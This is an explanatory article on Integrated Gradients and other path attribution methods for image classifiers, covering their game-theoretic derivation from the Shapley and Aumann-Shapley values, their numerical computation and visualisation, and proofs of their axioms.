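# Path attribution for image classifiers, its origins in game theory and its axioms

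## What path attribution computes

Path attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a neural network, most often an image classifier. A path method starts from a reference image, such as an all-black one, changes it gradually into the image under study, and adds up the network's gradients along the way. This gives one number for each pixel value, and the numbers sum to the difference between the classifier's scores for the two images. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the best-known path method, Integrated Gradients (IG), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), they argued for it from axioms, which are properties that any attribution ought to have. One of their examples was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. A specialist with a borderline case might want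 to know which spots on the photograph raised the grade.

### The classifier as a function

A colour image is a list of numbers. The 2016 experiments used Inception, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 object classes of the ImageNet dataset. Its input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour intensities each, which makes 150,528 numbers. This list is the vector $x$, and each entry $x_i$ is a feature. The network computes a raw score, the logit, for every class, and a last step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The function $F$ takes $x$ and returns a single number, either the logit or the probability of one chosen class.

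The choice between logit and probability affects the result. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the derivative of a class probability $p$ contains the derivative of that class's logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$, plus terms from the logits of all the other classes. At $p = 0.99$ the multiplier is about 0.01. An attribution of the probability therefore concerns why the network chose this class over the others, while an attribution of the logit concerns only that class's raw score. The 2017 paper lets $F$ run from 0 to 1, whereas a recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), uses the logit.

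An attribution is a vector with one number per feature, each giving that feature's share in the output. Path methods compare the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a second input that represents absent features, and divide the difference $F(x) - F(x')$ among the features. The usual baseline for photographs is a black image. This choice is contested because, as Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) point out in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, an absent feature in an image has no unambiguous definition.

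### Why the gradient is not enough

The gradient of $F$ at $x$ is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial F/\partial x_i$. Each derivative measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. For a linear model, these derivatives are the model's coefficients, which practitioners have long read as a measure of importance. It seems natural to read a deep network's gradient the same way.

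In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues examined the gradients for a photograph that Inception labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out parts of those regions, the label stayed the same and the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the prediction had not depended on those parts. Most of the large gradients in the altered photograph were also outside the camera.

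A function of one variable shows how this can happen. Let

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. Starting from $f(0) = 0$, the function climbs with slope 1 until $x = 1$, and from there on it stays at 1. Take 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input. The output has risen from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the only thing that could have raised it, yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0. The name for this is saturation: the function has gone flat, and the gradient of a feature is near zero although the feature mattered on the way there.

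Real classifiers behave in much the same way. In the 2016 study, the researchers took thirty random ImageNet photographs and scaled the brightness of each from zero up to its actual value. The score of the top class flattened in all thirty cases, in most of them by the time brightness reached about a fifth of its actual value. Softmax alone cannot be the cause, because the logits flattened too. The researchers guessed that good training produces the effect, because once a network has learned a feature well, a typical input lies far from any decision boundary and small changes to it make no difference.

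### From a path to a formula

If the gradient at the input comes too late, the remedy is to collect gradients earlier. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be a path, a continuous curve of inputs with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$, where $\alpha$ measures progress from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \gamma_i'(\alpha).$$

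Each term of the sum belongs to one feature. Integrate the terms separately and you have the general path method:

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x, x') = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \gamma_i'(\alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

The first factor is the sensitivity of the output to feature $i$ at the current point on the path. The second is the rate at which feature $i$ changes along the path. Their product is the rate at which feature $i$ is changing the output there, so a feature gains no attribution while its value is not changing or while the output is insensitive to it.

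IG uses the straight line $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Every feature then moves at the constant speed $x_i - x_i'$, which can come out of the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = \underbrace{(x_i - x_i')}_{\text{distance travelled}} \times \underbrace{\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha}_{\text{average gradient}}.$$

The attribution of a feature is the distance from its baseline value to its input value, multiplied by its average gradient along the path. In the one-variable example, the distance is 2, and the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is therefore one half, and the attribution is 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. A drawback of multiplying by distance is that, with a black baseline, a black pixel in the photograph gets an attribution of exactly zero, even if it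 belongs to the object that the network has recognised.

With a single feature there is nothing to divide. Two features are enough to show what the path does, and the function

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2,$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, will serve as a running example. Its output goes from 0 to 1. Its partial derivatives are $x_2^2$ for the first feature and $2x_1x_2$ for the second.

On the straight line both features equal $\alpha$, so the derivatives are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$, which integrate to $1/3$ and $2/3$. A corner path changes one feature at a time. If $x_1$ moves first, the product stays at 0 because $x_2$ is still 0, so the attribution to $x_1$ is 0. Then $x_2$ moves with $x_1$ already at 1, and the attribution to $x_2$ is 1. If $x_2$ moves first, the two attributions swap.

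| Path from (0,0) to (1,1) | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Corner path, $x_1$ first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corner path, $x_2$ first | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient at the input is $(1, 2)$. It has the same proportions as IG here, but its components sum to 3, which does not equal the change in the output.

The total is 1 on every path because the feature terms add up to the rate of change of $F$, and integrating that rate from start to finish gives the difference between the values of $F$ at the endpoints. The individual shares can differ from path to path. Sarpong and Commey conclude that attribution is underdetermined without further assumptions, and the table supports this, since all three rows are correct path integrals of the same function between the same two points. Preferring the first row therefore requires a reason to prefer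 the straight line. The proposed reasons come mostly from game theory and the economics of cost sharing.

### Computing it on a real network

A deep network has no convenient formula for the integral, so IG in practice is a sum over $m$ interpolated images:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\!\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}.$$

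The procedure is short:

1. Choose the class, the baseline and the number of steps $m$.
2. For each $k$ from 1 to $m$, mix baseline and input to get the image $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$. With a black baseline these are simply darkened copies of the photograph.
3. Run the network on each image and compute the gradient of $F$ by backpropagation.
4. Average the $m$ gradients and multiply each entry by $x_i - x_i'$.
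5. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$. If the gap is too large, increase $m$ and start again.

One backward pass gives the derivatives for all 150,528 features, so the number of passes grows with $m$ and not with the number of pixels.

In the running example, ten steps give attributions of 0.385 and 0.770, which add up to 1.155 instead of the true total of 1. With a hundred steps, the total is 1.015. For deep networks, Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

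Later measurements suggest that the low end of that range is optimistic for large image networks. In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Swain and Singhi (2024) ran IG with Inception-v3 on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the gap between the two totals relative to the true difference. It was 0.708 with 16 images along the path, 0.374 with 32, 0.166 with 64 and 0.066 with 128. Part of the error arises because evenly spaced steps put few images around $\alpha = 0.1$, where the gradients change fastest as the darkened photograph first becomes bright enough for the network to respond to it. Moving the sample points towards that stretch cut the error at 16 images to 0.404 but made almost no difference at 128. Other models need far fewer steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) integrates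 from a black baseline to credit routes through a network's neurons, and its gap was already below 1% with eight steps, the smallest setting. Because no step count is safe for every network, the procedure includes step 5.

Passing the check in step 5 does not guarantee accurate attributions. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error of the summed integral. If one pixel's attribution is too high and another's is too low by the same amount, the errors cancel in the sum and the gap is zero, even though both attributions are wrong. Swain and Singhi therefore treat the gap as a lower bound on the true error.

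### What the flat stretches contribute

The case for IG so far is that it includes gradients from the part of the path where the output is rising. It also includes gradients from the flat part, and on ImageNet models these have a large effect on the attributions. Miglani and colleagues split the path where the logit had completed 90% of its total rise and computed the attributions of each part separately for 2,500 photographs. With Inception-v3, the split fell on average at $\alpha = 0.28$. The attributions from the nearly flat part sum to only 10% of the change in output, but as a vector they were on average about 2.5 times as large as those from the rising part. For ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the ratio was about 1.7 to 1.8.

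The chain rule resolves this apparent contradiction. A flat output means that the sum over features is near zero, but the individual terms can still be large if they have opposite signs. If one pixel contributes +5 and its neighbour −5, the output does not change, but both numbers go into the result. Such cancellation is impossible in the one-variable function but can easily occur in an image with 150,528 features. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) divides the path in the same way and regards the gradients from the flat region as low quality. Discarding them, however, means that the attributions no longer sum to the full difference. As an easy precaution, Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path before trusting the total.

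### From numbers to an attribution map

People usually view attributions as an image, called an attribution map. Making one requires several decisions that the axioms don't determine.

Each pixel has three attributions, one each for red, green and blue, which are usually added together. If the display shows only magnitudes, the order of operations matters. Channel values of +0.3, −0.3 and 0 give 0 if you add them before taking the absolute value and 0.6 if you add them after. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) adds the channels before taking the absolute value in its maps.

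A positive attribution means that the feature raised the score along the path from the baseline, and a negative one means that it lowered the score. In the 2017 retina example, the map showed positive values in green and negative ones in red. The lesions were green at the rim and red inside, which the researchers took as a sign that the network responds to a lesion's boundary. A map of magnitudes alone would not have shown this difference. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, warn that dropping the sign can also make the maps of two very different networks look alike. They still accept hiding negative values after a first look, because these often line the other side of an edge that positive values already mark. Sometimes, however, a whole object is negative because it counts against the predicted class, and it should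 then stay visible.

Choosing the brightness of each pixel is difficult because a few pixels have very large attributions and a great many have small ones. One rule scales the attributions so that the largest gets the full brightness of 255. In a photograph of a fireboat, Sundararajan and colleagues found that this made only about the top 500 pixels visible, which held 7.7% of the total attribution. The map showed some of the water jets but not the boat. Across 63 images of about a million pixels each, a viewer would have had to see around 150,000 pixels to cover 80% of the attribution. The researchers therefore clipped the attributions, giving every value above the 99th percentile full brightness. For the fireboat, this raised the faintest of the pixels needed to cover 75% of the positive attribution from a brightness of about 10, which looks black, to about 50. The drawback is that the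 top 1% of pixels become indistinguishable from one another.

When a map highlights something odd, the oddity may lie in the network, in the attribution method or in the display. In one of the 2017 examples, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG highlights pixels on the leaf. The network may use leaves as evidence for butterflies, or the method may put credit in the wrong place. There is no independent record of the correct attributions to check against, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of mixed up faults in the network, faults in the method and the side effects of altering the image, so they turned to axioms. A proof can establish whether a method satisfies an axiom for every network that meets the proof's conditions. Experiments are still needed to find out whether the maps are useful, and they come after the proofs here because they test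 a method whose formal properties are already known.

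## How the method derives from the Shapley value and cost sharing

Most of the axioms behind IG come from game theory. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked what a game is worth to each of its players. His answer, the Shapley value, divides a total among the people who produced it together. Economists later used it to divide shared costs and extended it from a few large players to very many tiny ones. This extended version has the same formula as IG. The derivation gives a reason to choose the straight line from baseline to input over the many other possible paths.

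### Shapley's value

A cooperative game has $n$ players and a function $v$, where $v(S)$ is the total that a group $S$ of players can earn without the others, and $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Suppose the players are a landowner and two labourers. The owner and one labourer can harvest 60 sacks of grain, and a second labourer adds nothing. Then $v(S)$ is 60 if $S$ contains the owner and at least one labourer, and 0 otherwise. Shapley wanted a rule that turns any such $v$ into one number per player.

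He started from conditions that the rule should meet. In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, Neyman (1989) names four of them, one of which, the null player axiom, also goes by the name of dummy:

- *Efficiency.* The players' numbers add up to $v(N)$, the earnings of the full group $N$.
- *Symmetry.* Two players who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them get the same number.
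- *Dummy.* A player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- *Additivity.* If two games are added together, each player's number in the combined game is the sum of that player's numbers in the two games.

Exactly one rule meets all four conditions. The argument starts with simple games in which a group earns $c$ if it includes every member of some set $T$, and nothing otherwise. Players outside $T$ are dummies and get zero. Those inside are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them $c/|T|$. Every game is a sum of such games, some with a negative $c$, so by additivity each player gets the sum of their shares in those games. The harvest is a sum of three: 60 for the owner and the first labourer, 60 for the owner and the second labourer, and −60 for all three players, which corrects the double counting. The owner therefore gets 30 + 30 − 20 = 40 sacks, and each labourer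 gets 30 − 20 = 10.

The general formula is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is player $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$, the amount the group's earnings rise when $i$ joins. Of the $n!$ orders in which the players can arrive, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ have exactly the members of $S$ ahead of $i$, and the fraction in front is the share of such orders. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average marginal contribution over all orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In the harvest, the first labourer adds to the earnings in only one of the six orders, when the owner comes first and this labourer second. The labourer adds 60 in that order, so the labourer's Shapley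 value is 60/6 = 10.

### One corner path for every order

To apply this to a classifier, let the features be the players, and let a feature join by switching from its baseline value to its input value. The game is

$$v(S) = F(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}) - F(x'),$$

where the features in $S$ have their input values and all others have their baseline values. Each order of arrival is now a corner path. While feature $i$ moves, nothing else does, so the whole change in $F$ on that stretch goes to $i$, and this change is the marginal contribution of $i$. Averaging the attributions over all $n!$ corner paths gives the Shapley value. It is an ensemble of path methods, meaning a weighted average over several paths, whereas IG uses a single path.

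In the running example, $F = x_1x_2^2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the two corner paths gave $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The Shapley value is their average, $(1/2, 1/2)$, whereas IG gives $(1/3, 2/3)$.

The two results differ because the game contains only the values of $F$ at the four corners of the square, which are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The functions $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^7x_2$ have the same corner values, so they too have the Shapley value $(1/2, 1/2)$. IG also depends on the values of $F$ between the corners, so it gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ for $x_1x_2$ but $(7/8, 1/8)$ for $x_1^7x_2$.

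### Several games from one model

Shapley's axioms single out one rule for a given $v$, but a classifier does not define $v$. Researchers have to decide what the model's output should be when a feature is absent, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that different decisions lead to very different attributions. Some researchers retrain the model without the feature. Others set the feature to its baseline value, as in the formula above, which the paper calls Baseline Shapley. One can also average Baseline Shapley over many baselines, or use a conditional expectation, the average output over all data that agree with the input on the features in $S$.

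One of the paper's examples, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(5,1)$, shows how much the attributions depend on the definition. Under the paper's definition of Baseline Shapley, each feature should get 1/2, because the minimum stays at 0 until both features are present. The paper instead gives 2.5 and −1.5. Those figures match a different game, in which an absent feature drops out of the minimum. The value of that game is 5 for $x_1$ alone, 1 for $x_2$ alone, and 1 for both together.

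Conditional expectations can even give a non-zero attribution to a feature that the model does not use. Let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_2^2$, and suppose that nearly all examples are $(1,1)$ or $(1,2)$, in equal numbers, with a rare $(5,5)$. The output at $(5,5)$ is 25 and the average output is about 2.5, which leaves about 22.5 to divide between the features. Knowing either $x_1 = 5$ or $x_2 = 5$ is enough to identify the example, so each feature gets about 11.25, although $F$ does not depend on $x_1$. The dummy axiom still holds for $v$, where $x_1$ is not a dummy because it carries information about the example, but it fails for $F$. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The conditional version gave the other seven non-zero attributions, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

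The problem is worse with continuous features, because an example's exact values rarely occur elsewhere in the data. When they don't, conditioning on any one feature leaves only the example itself, so the first feature in each order receives the whole difference. Averaging over the orders then gives all features equal attributions, whatever the model computes. Smoothing the data helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for how much to smooth. Baseline Shapley avoids this problem because it needs only $F$, $x$ and $x'$. IG needs the same inputs, so Baseline Shapley is the version to compare it with.

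### From whole features to small units

In Baseline Shapley, a pixel changes from black to its full brightness all at once. The Aumann-Shapley value, named after Shapley and the game theorist Robert Aumann, instead divides this change into small increments and treats each one as a separate player. This idea leads to IG in five steps.

1. Cut each feature into $m$ equal units. One unit of feature $i$ moves that feature by $(x_i - x_i')/m$. With $n$ features there are $nm$ units.
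2. Put all the units in a random order, with every order equally likely, so that units of different features mix. Compute the Shapley value of each unit. The attribution of a feature is the sum over its $m$ units.
3. Work out what the input looks like when a given unit arrives. To do so, give every unit a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which again makes all orders equally likely. If our unit arrives at time $t$, every other unit is already in place with probability $t$. For large $m$, then, about a fraction $t$ of every feature is in place. The standard deviation of this fraction is at most $1/(2\sqrt{m})$, which is 0.05 for $m = 100$. The input is therefore close to $x' + t(x - x')$, a point on the straight line.
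4. Approximate the unit's marginal contribution. The step is small, so the change in $F$ is roughly the derivative times the size of the step:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr) \cdot \frac{x_i - x_i'}{m}.$$

5. Average over the arrival time $t$ and add up the $m$ units of the feature. The factor $m$ cancels, and as $m$ grows the attribution approaches

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt,$$

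which is the formula for IG.

Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, states the limit as a theorem for continuously differentiable functions. The features are rescaled so that each runs from 0 to 1. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, if all players are small enough, each player's Shapley value differs from the integral along the diagonal by at most $\varepsilon$ times the player's size. A feature's units have a total size of 1 however finely you divide it, so their errors add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

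The running example can be checked by hand. With $m = 1$ each feature is a single unit, and the result is the ordinary Shapley value, $(1/2, 1/2)$. With $m = 2$ there are four half-steps, two for each feature. The two half-steps of the same feature are interchangeable, which leaves six equally likely orders:

| Order in which the features take their half-steps | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
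| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 5/12 | 7/12 |

In the order 1, 2, 1, 2, for instance, the first half-step of $x_1$ has no effect because $x_2$ is still 0. Then $x_2$ rises to 1/2. The next half-step of $x_1$ raises the output from 1/8 to 1/4, so the total attribution to $x_1$ is 1/8.

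For general $m$, one unit of $x_1$ raises the output by $x_2^2/m$. At time $t$ the average of $x_2^2$ is $t^2 + t(1-t)/m$. Integrating over $t$ and adding up the $m$ units gives $x_1$ a share of

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6m}.$$

This is 1/2 for $m = 1$, 5/12 for $m = 2$, 0.35 for $m = 10$ and 0.335 for $m = 100$. The limit is 1/3, which leaves 2/3 for $x_2$, the same split as with IG.

When the players are the whole pixels of a photograph, added to a black image in random order, about half of them have their full brightness at the halfway point and the rest are still black, so the network receives a speckled image. If the players are instead small units of each pixel's brightness, every pixel is at roughly half its brightness halfway through, and the network receives a dim copy of the photograph.

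The path in this derivation is a straight line because every unit had the same chance of arriving early. If the units of $x_2$ tended to arrive later than those of $x_1$, the path would be a curve. For example, if a fraction $t$ of $x_1$ but only $t^2$ of $x_2$ is in place by time $t$, the path is $(t, t^2)$, and the shares in the running example become 1/5 and 4/5. The straight line therefore depends on the assumption that no pixel has priority over another, which is reasonable when nothing is known about the pixels in advance.

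### How economists used it

Shapley's work reached neural networks through accounting. In *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, Shubik (1984) recalls that in 1962 he proposed treating Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions that a firm could use to assign joint costs and set internal prices.

In a cost-sharing problem, each agent $i$ demands a quantity $x_i$ of some good, and the agents must divide the cost $C(x)$ of producing everything together. The direct approach treats each agent's whole demand as one player and defines $v(S)$ as the cost of serving only the agents in $S$. Moulin (2002) calls this the Shapley-Shubik method in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*. It is Baseline Shapley with the baseline at zero.

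Aumann and Shapley were interested in games in which no single player has special significance, such as a large market. Their RAND memorandum *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968) extended the value to such games, and a book followed in 1974. *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) recounts how Louis Billera, David Heath and Joseph Raanan then turned the theory into a way of setting prices. An early application was to internal telephone bills. Sprumont's *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005) explains that under Aumann-Shapley pricing, each unit of each good is a separate player, and an agent pays the sum of the prices of the units it consumes. The five-step derivation uses these same units.

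An example shows why one might prefer to charge every agent the same price per unit. Two agents order 5 units and 1 unit of the same good, and the total cost is the cube of the number of units, $6^3 = 216$. Sundararajan and Najmi work out both methods for this cost function. Under Aumann-Shapley, the agents pay 180 and 36, which is 36 per unit for both. Under Shapley-Shubik, they pay 170 and 46, so the larger customer pays 34 per unit and the smaller one pays 46.

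Several economists asked which axioms lead to the Aumann-Shapley method. In *Allocation of Shared Costs* (1982), Billera and Heath showed that exactly one procedure has four properties they considered desirable. Leonard Mirman and Yair Tauman obtained a related result the same year, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025). In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (1999), Friedman and Moulin compared the method with two rivals. They showed that Aumann-Shapley is the only method satisfying additivity and dummy in which the units of measurement do not matter and customers for the same good pay its average cost, as in the example with the cube. In *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004), Friedman proved directly that additive methods are sums of path methods.

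Sundararajan and colleagues drew on this literature in 2017. They observed that IG corresponds to the Aumann-Shapley method and that a cost-sharing problem is an attribution problem with the baseline fixed at zero. The terms translate as follows:

| Cost sharing | Image classifier |
|---|---|
| Agent $i$ | Pixel $i$ (in a colour image, one of its three channels) |
| Demand $x_i$ | Pixel value $x_i$ |
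| Zero demand | Baseline $x'$ |
| Cost $C(x)$ | Score $F(x)$ |
| Cost share | Attribution |
| Price per unit | Average gradient along the path |

The last row explains why the IG formula multiplies a distance by an average gradient. An agent's bill is quantity times price, and the Aumann-Shapley price of a good is its average marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their final amounts.

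Economists considered some of the axioms open to dispute. Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, describe the dummy axiom as a ban on cross-subsidies, since nobody should pay for costs they do not cause. They contrast it with the principle that equal demands should cost the same even when one is more expensive to serve. Post offices follow both principles, charging the same to send a letter to a remote village as across town, but more to send one abroad.

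The case for the dummy axiom is much stronger for image classifiers. Moulin and Vohra mention a rule that violates dummy because it divides the total in proportion to demand. With a black baseline that scores zero, this rule satisfies completeness and linearity, but it credits every pixel according to its brightness. Its attribution map would therefore be the photograph itself, the same for every network apart from a scale factor.

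### What a classifier lacks

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron*, examined how far the cost-sharing setting matches that of neural networks. They found that economists had relied on several assumptions that a classifier does not meet:

- Costs never fall when demand rises. A class score, on the other hand, can fall when a pixel gets brighter, for example if the pixel belongs to an object of another class.
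- Cost shares are never negative, since an agent's demand can only add to the bill. In a classifier some features lower the score, and an attribution method needs negative numbers to express this.
- The cost function is smooth, in the sense that its derivatives exist everywhere and are continuous. Networks built from ReLUs have kinks at which the derivative jumps.
- Serving no demand costs nothing. A network can assign any score to its baseline.
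- The comparison point is zero demand, which has an obvious meaning because an agent who orders nothing is not taking part. Images have no equally natural zero.

Some of these differences matter more than others. A non-zero score at the baseline is harmless, because completeness already requires dividing only the difference $F(x) - F(x')$ among the inputs. The formula also doesn't depend on rising costs, because the five-step derivation used only smoothness. For a smooth $F$ with a given baseline, IG is therefore the limit of Shapley values whether the score rises or falls along the path.

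The economists proved that only certain methods satisfy certain axioms, but their proofs concern functions that never decrease and shares that are never negative. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that such results do not automatically carry over to networks and that one of the 2017 uniqueness claims is false as stated.

### Where the two values disagree

Even with a fixed baseline, a user has to choose whether to treat each feature as one large player or as many small ones. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated the choice with $\min(x_1, x_2)$, baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, where the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line the inputs are $(t, 3t)$, so $x_1$ is the smaller. The derivative is therefore 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and IG gives $(1, 0)$. The corner paths move one feature at a time. The minimum stays at 0 until the second feature starts to move, so that feature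 receives all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley value, $(1/2, 1/2)$.

IG and the Shapley value can divide credit differently, as when the inputs are one left glove and three right gloves and the output is the number of pairs. IG gives the left glove all the credit because left gloves are scarce, so an extra one would make another pair and an extra right glove would not. The Shapley value splits the credit equally between the left glove and the right gloves because removing either side would leave no pairs. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

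The choice affects how one should read an attribution map. Suppose a network's score for "bird" equals its evidence for a beak or its evidence for a wing, whichever is weaker. If the beak evidence is weaker all along the path, IG highlights only the beak. The score would still drop to zero without a wing, but a viewer might conclude from the map that the network ignores wings.

IG can also change abruptly here. For the input $(1, 1.01)$ it gives $(1, 0)$, and for $(1, 0.99)$ it gives $(0, 0.99)$, so a tiny change in $x_2$ moves all the credit from one feature to the other. The Shapley value changes only from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.495, 0.495)$. The Shapley value behaves better in this respect, whereas the equal unit price in the cube example was a reason to prefer Aumann-Shapley.

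For images, IG is usually chosen over averaging across corner paths because it takes less computation. Sundararajan and colleagues considered an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one. It has 10,000! corner paths, a number with 35,660 digits. Averaging over all of them is impossible, so one has to sample, and even a single random path takes 10,000 calls to the network because the pixels switch one at a time. IG usually needs a few hundred calls at most.

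A single order is also not enough, because the attributions from one corner path can be far from the average. In the running example, one order puts the share of $x_1$ at either 0 or 1, and it takes 100 sampled orders to reduce the standard error to 0.05. On the 100 by 100 picture, 100 orders would take a million calls. Grouping the pixels into 100 patches would reduce this to 10,000 calls, but would give one number per patch instead of one per pixel.

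The speckled mixtures of photograph and baseline along the corner paths may look unlike any image the network was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues also speculated that the network's responses to these mixtures could distort the attributions.

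## Proofs that path methods satisfy the axioms, and the conditions they need

IG and the Shapley value can divide the same score differently, yet both satisfy seven axioms: completeness, dummy, linearity, implementation invariance, sensitivity(a), symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance. The first four hold on any path that doesn't depend on the model. Sensitivity(a) needs a path along which no feature reverses direction, while symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance depend on the path's shape. All the proofs assume an exact integral and a function whose derivatives exist along the path, and real networks do not always meet these conditions.

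### Axioms that hold on every path

Completeness requires the attributions to sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. For a path method, this follows from the chain rule:

$$\sum_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}F(\gamma(t))\,dt = F(x) - F(x').$$

This lets a user read attributions as parts of a score. If a black image scores 0 and a photograph scores 0.9, a group of pixels whose attributions total 0.45 accounts for half the score. Sundararajan and colleagues used IG this way on a chemistry network, where pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction and all other pairs contributed −3%. The plain gradient fails the axiom, as the running example showed.

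Completeness alone is a weak condition. A rule that gives the whole difference to the top left pixel satisfies it. So does a rule that gives every pixel an equal share, which makes every attribution map a uniform grey.

Dummy rules out both because it requires an attribution of zero for any feature on which $F$ does not depend. If a network crops the border off a photograph before classifying it, the border pixels must get zero. Path methods satisfy this axiom because the partial derivative for such a pixel is zero everywhere, so its integral is also zero. The equal split fails because it gives border pixels the same attribution as all the others. It satisfies the other six axioms, so without dummy the list would admit a method that does not show which pixels matter.

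Linearity requires the attributions of $aF + bG$ to be $a$ times those of $F$ plus $b$ times those of $G$. Path methods satisfy it because differentiation and integration are both linear. If a system averages the logits of two networks, the map for the average logit is the average of the two maps. Taking absolute values of the attributions breaks linearity. For $F(x) = x$ and $G(x) = -x$, with baseline 0 and input 1, IG gives 1 and −1. The absolute values sum to 2, but $F + G$ is zero everywhere, so its attribution is 0. Paths that depend on the model can also break linearity, because $F$, $G$ and their sum may each have a different path.

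Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. For example, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes no score for any photograph, so it should not change the map. Path methods satisfy this axiom because they use only the gradient of $F$, which depends on the function and not on how a network computes it. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted the axiom because a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training from different starting points can end at different parameters for the same function.

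### Why finite differences fail

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are methods that pass the score backwards from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. To get past saturation, DeepLIFT in its basic form replaces the derivative of each ReLU with a ratio: the change in the ReLU's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in its argument. Sundararajan and colleagues showed with two small networks that the result depends on the implementation:

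$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The two functions are equal everywhere. For $x_1 \ge 1$ the expressions inside the outer ReLU are identical, and for $x_1 < 1$ both outputs are 0. Both functions output 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ and 1 at the input $(3,1)$.

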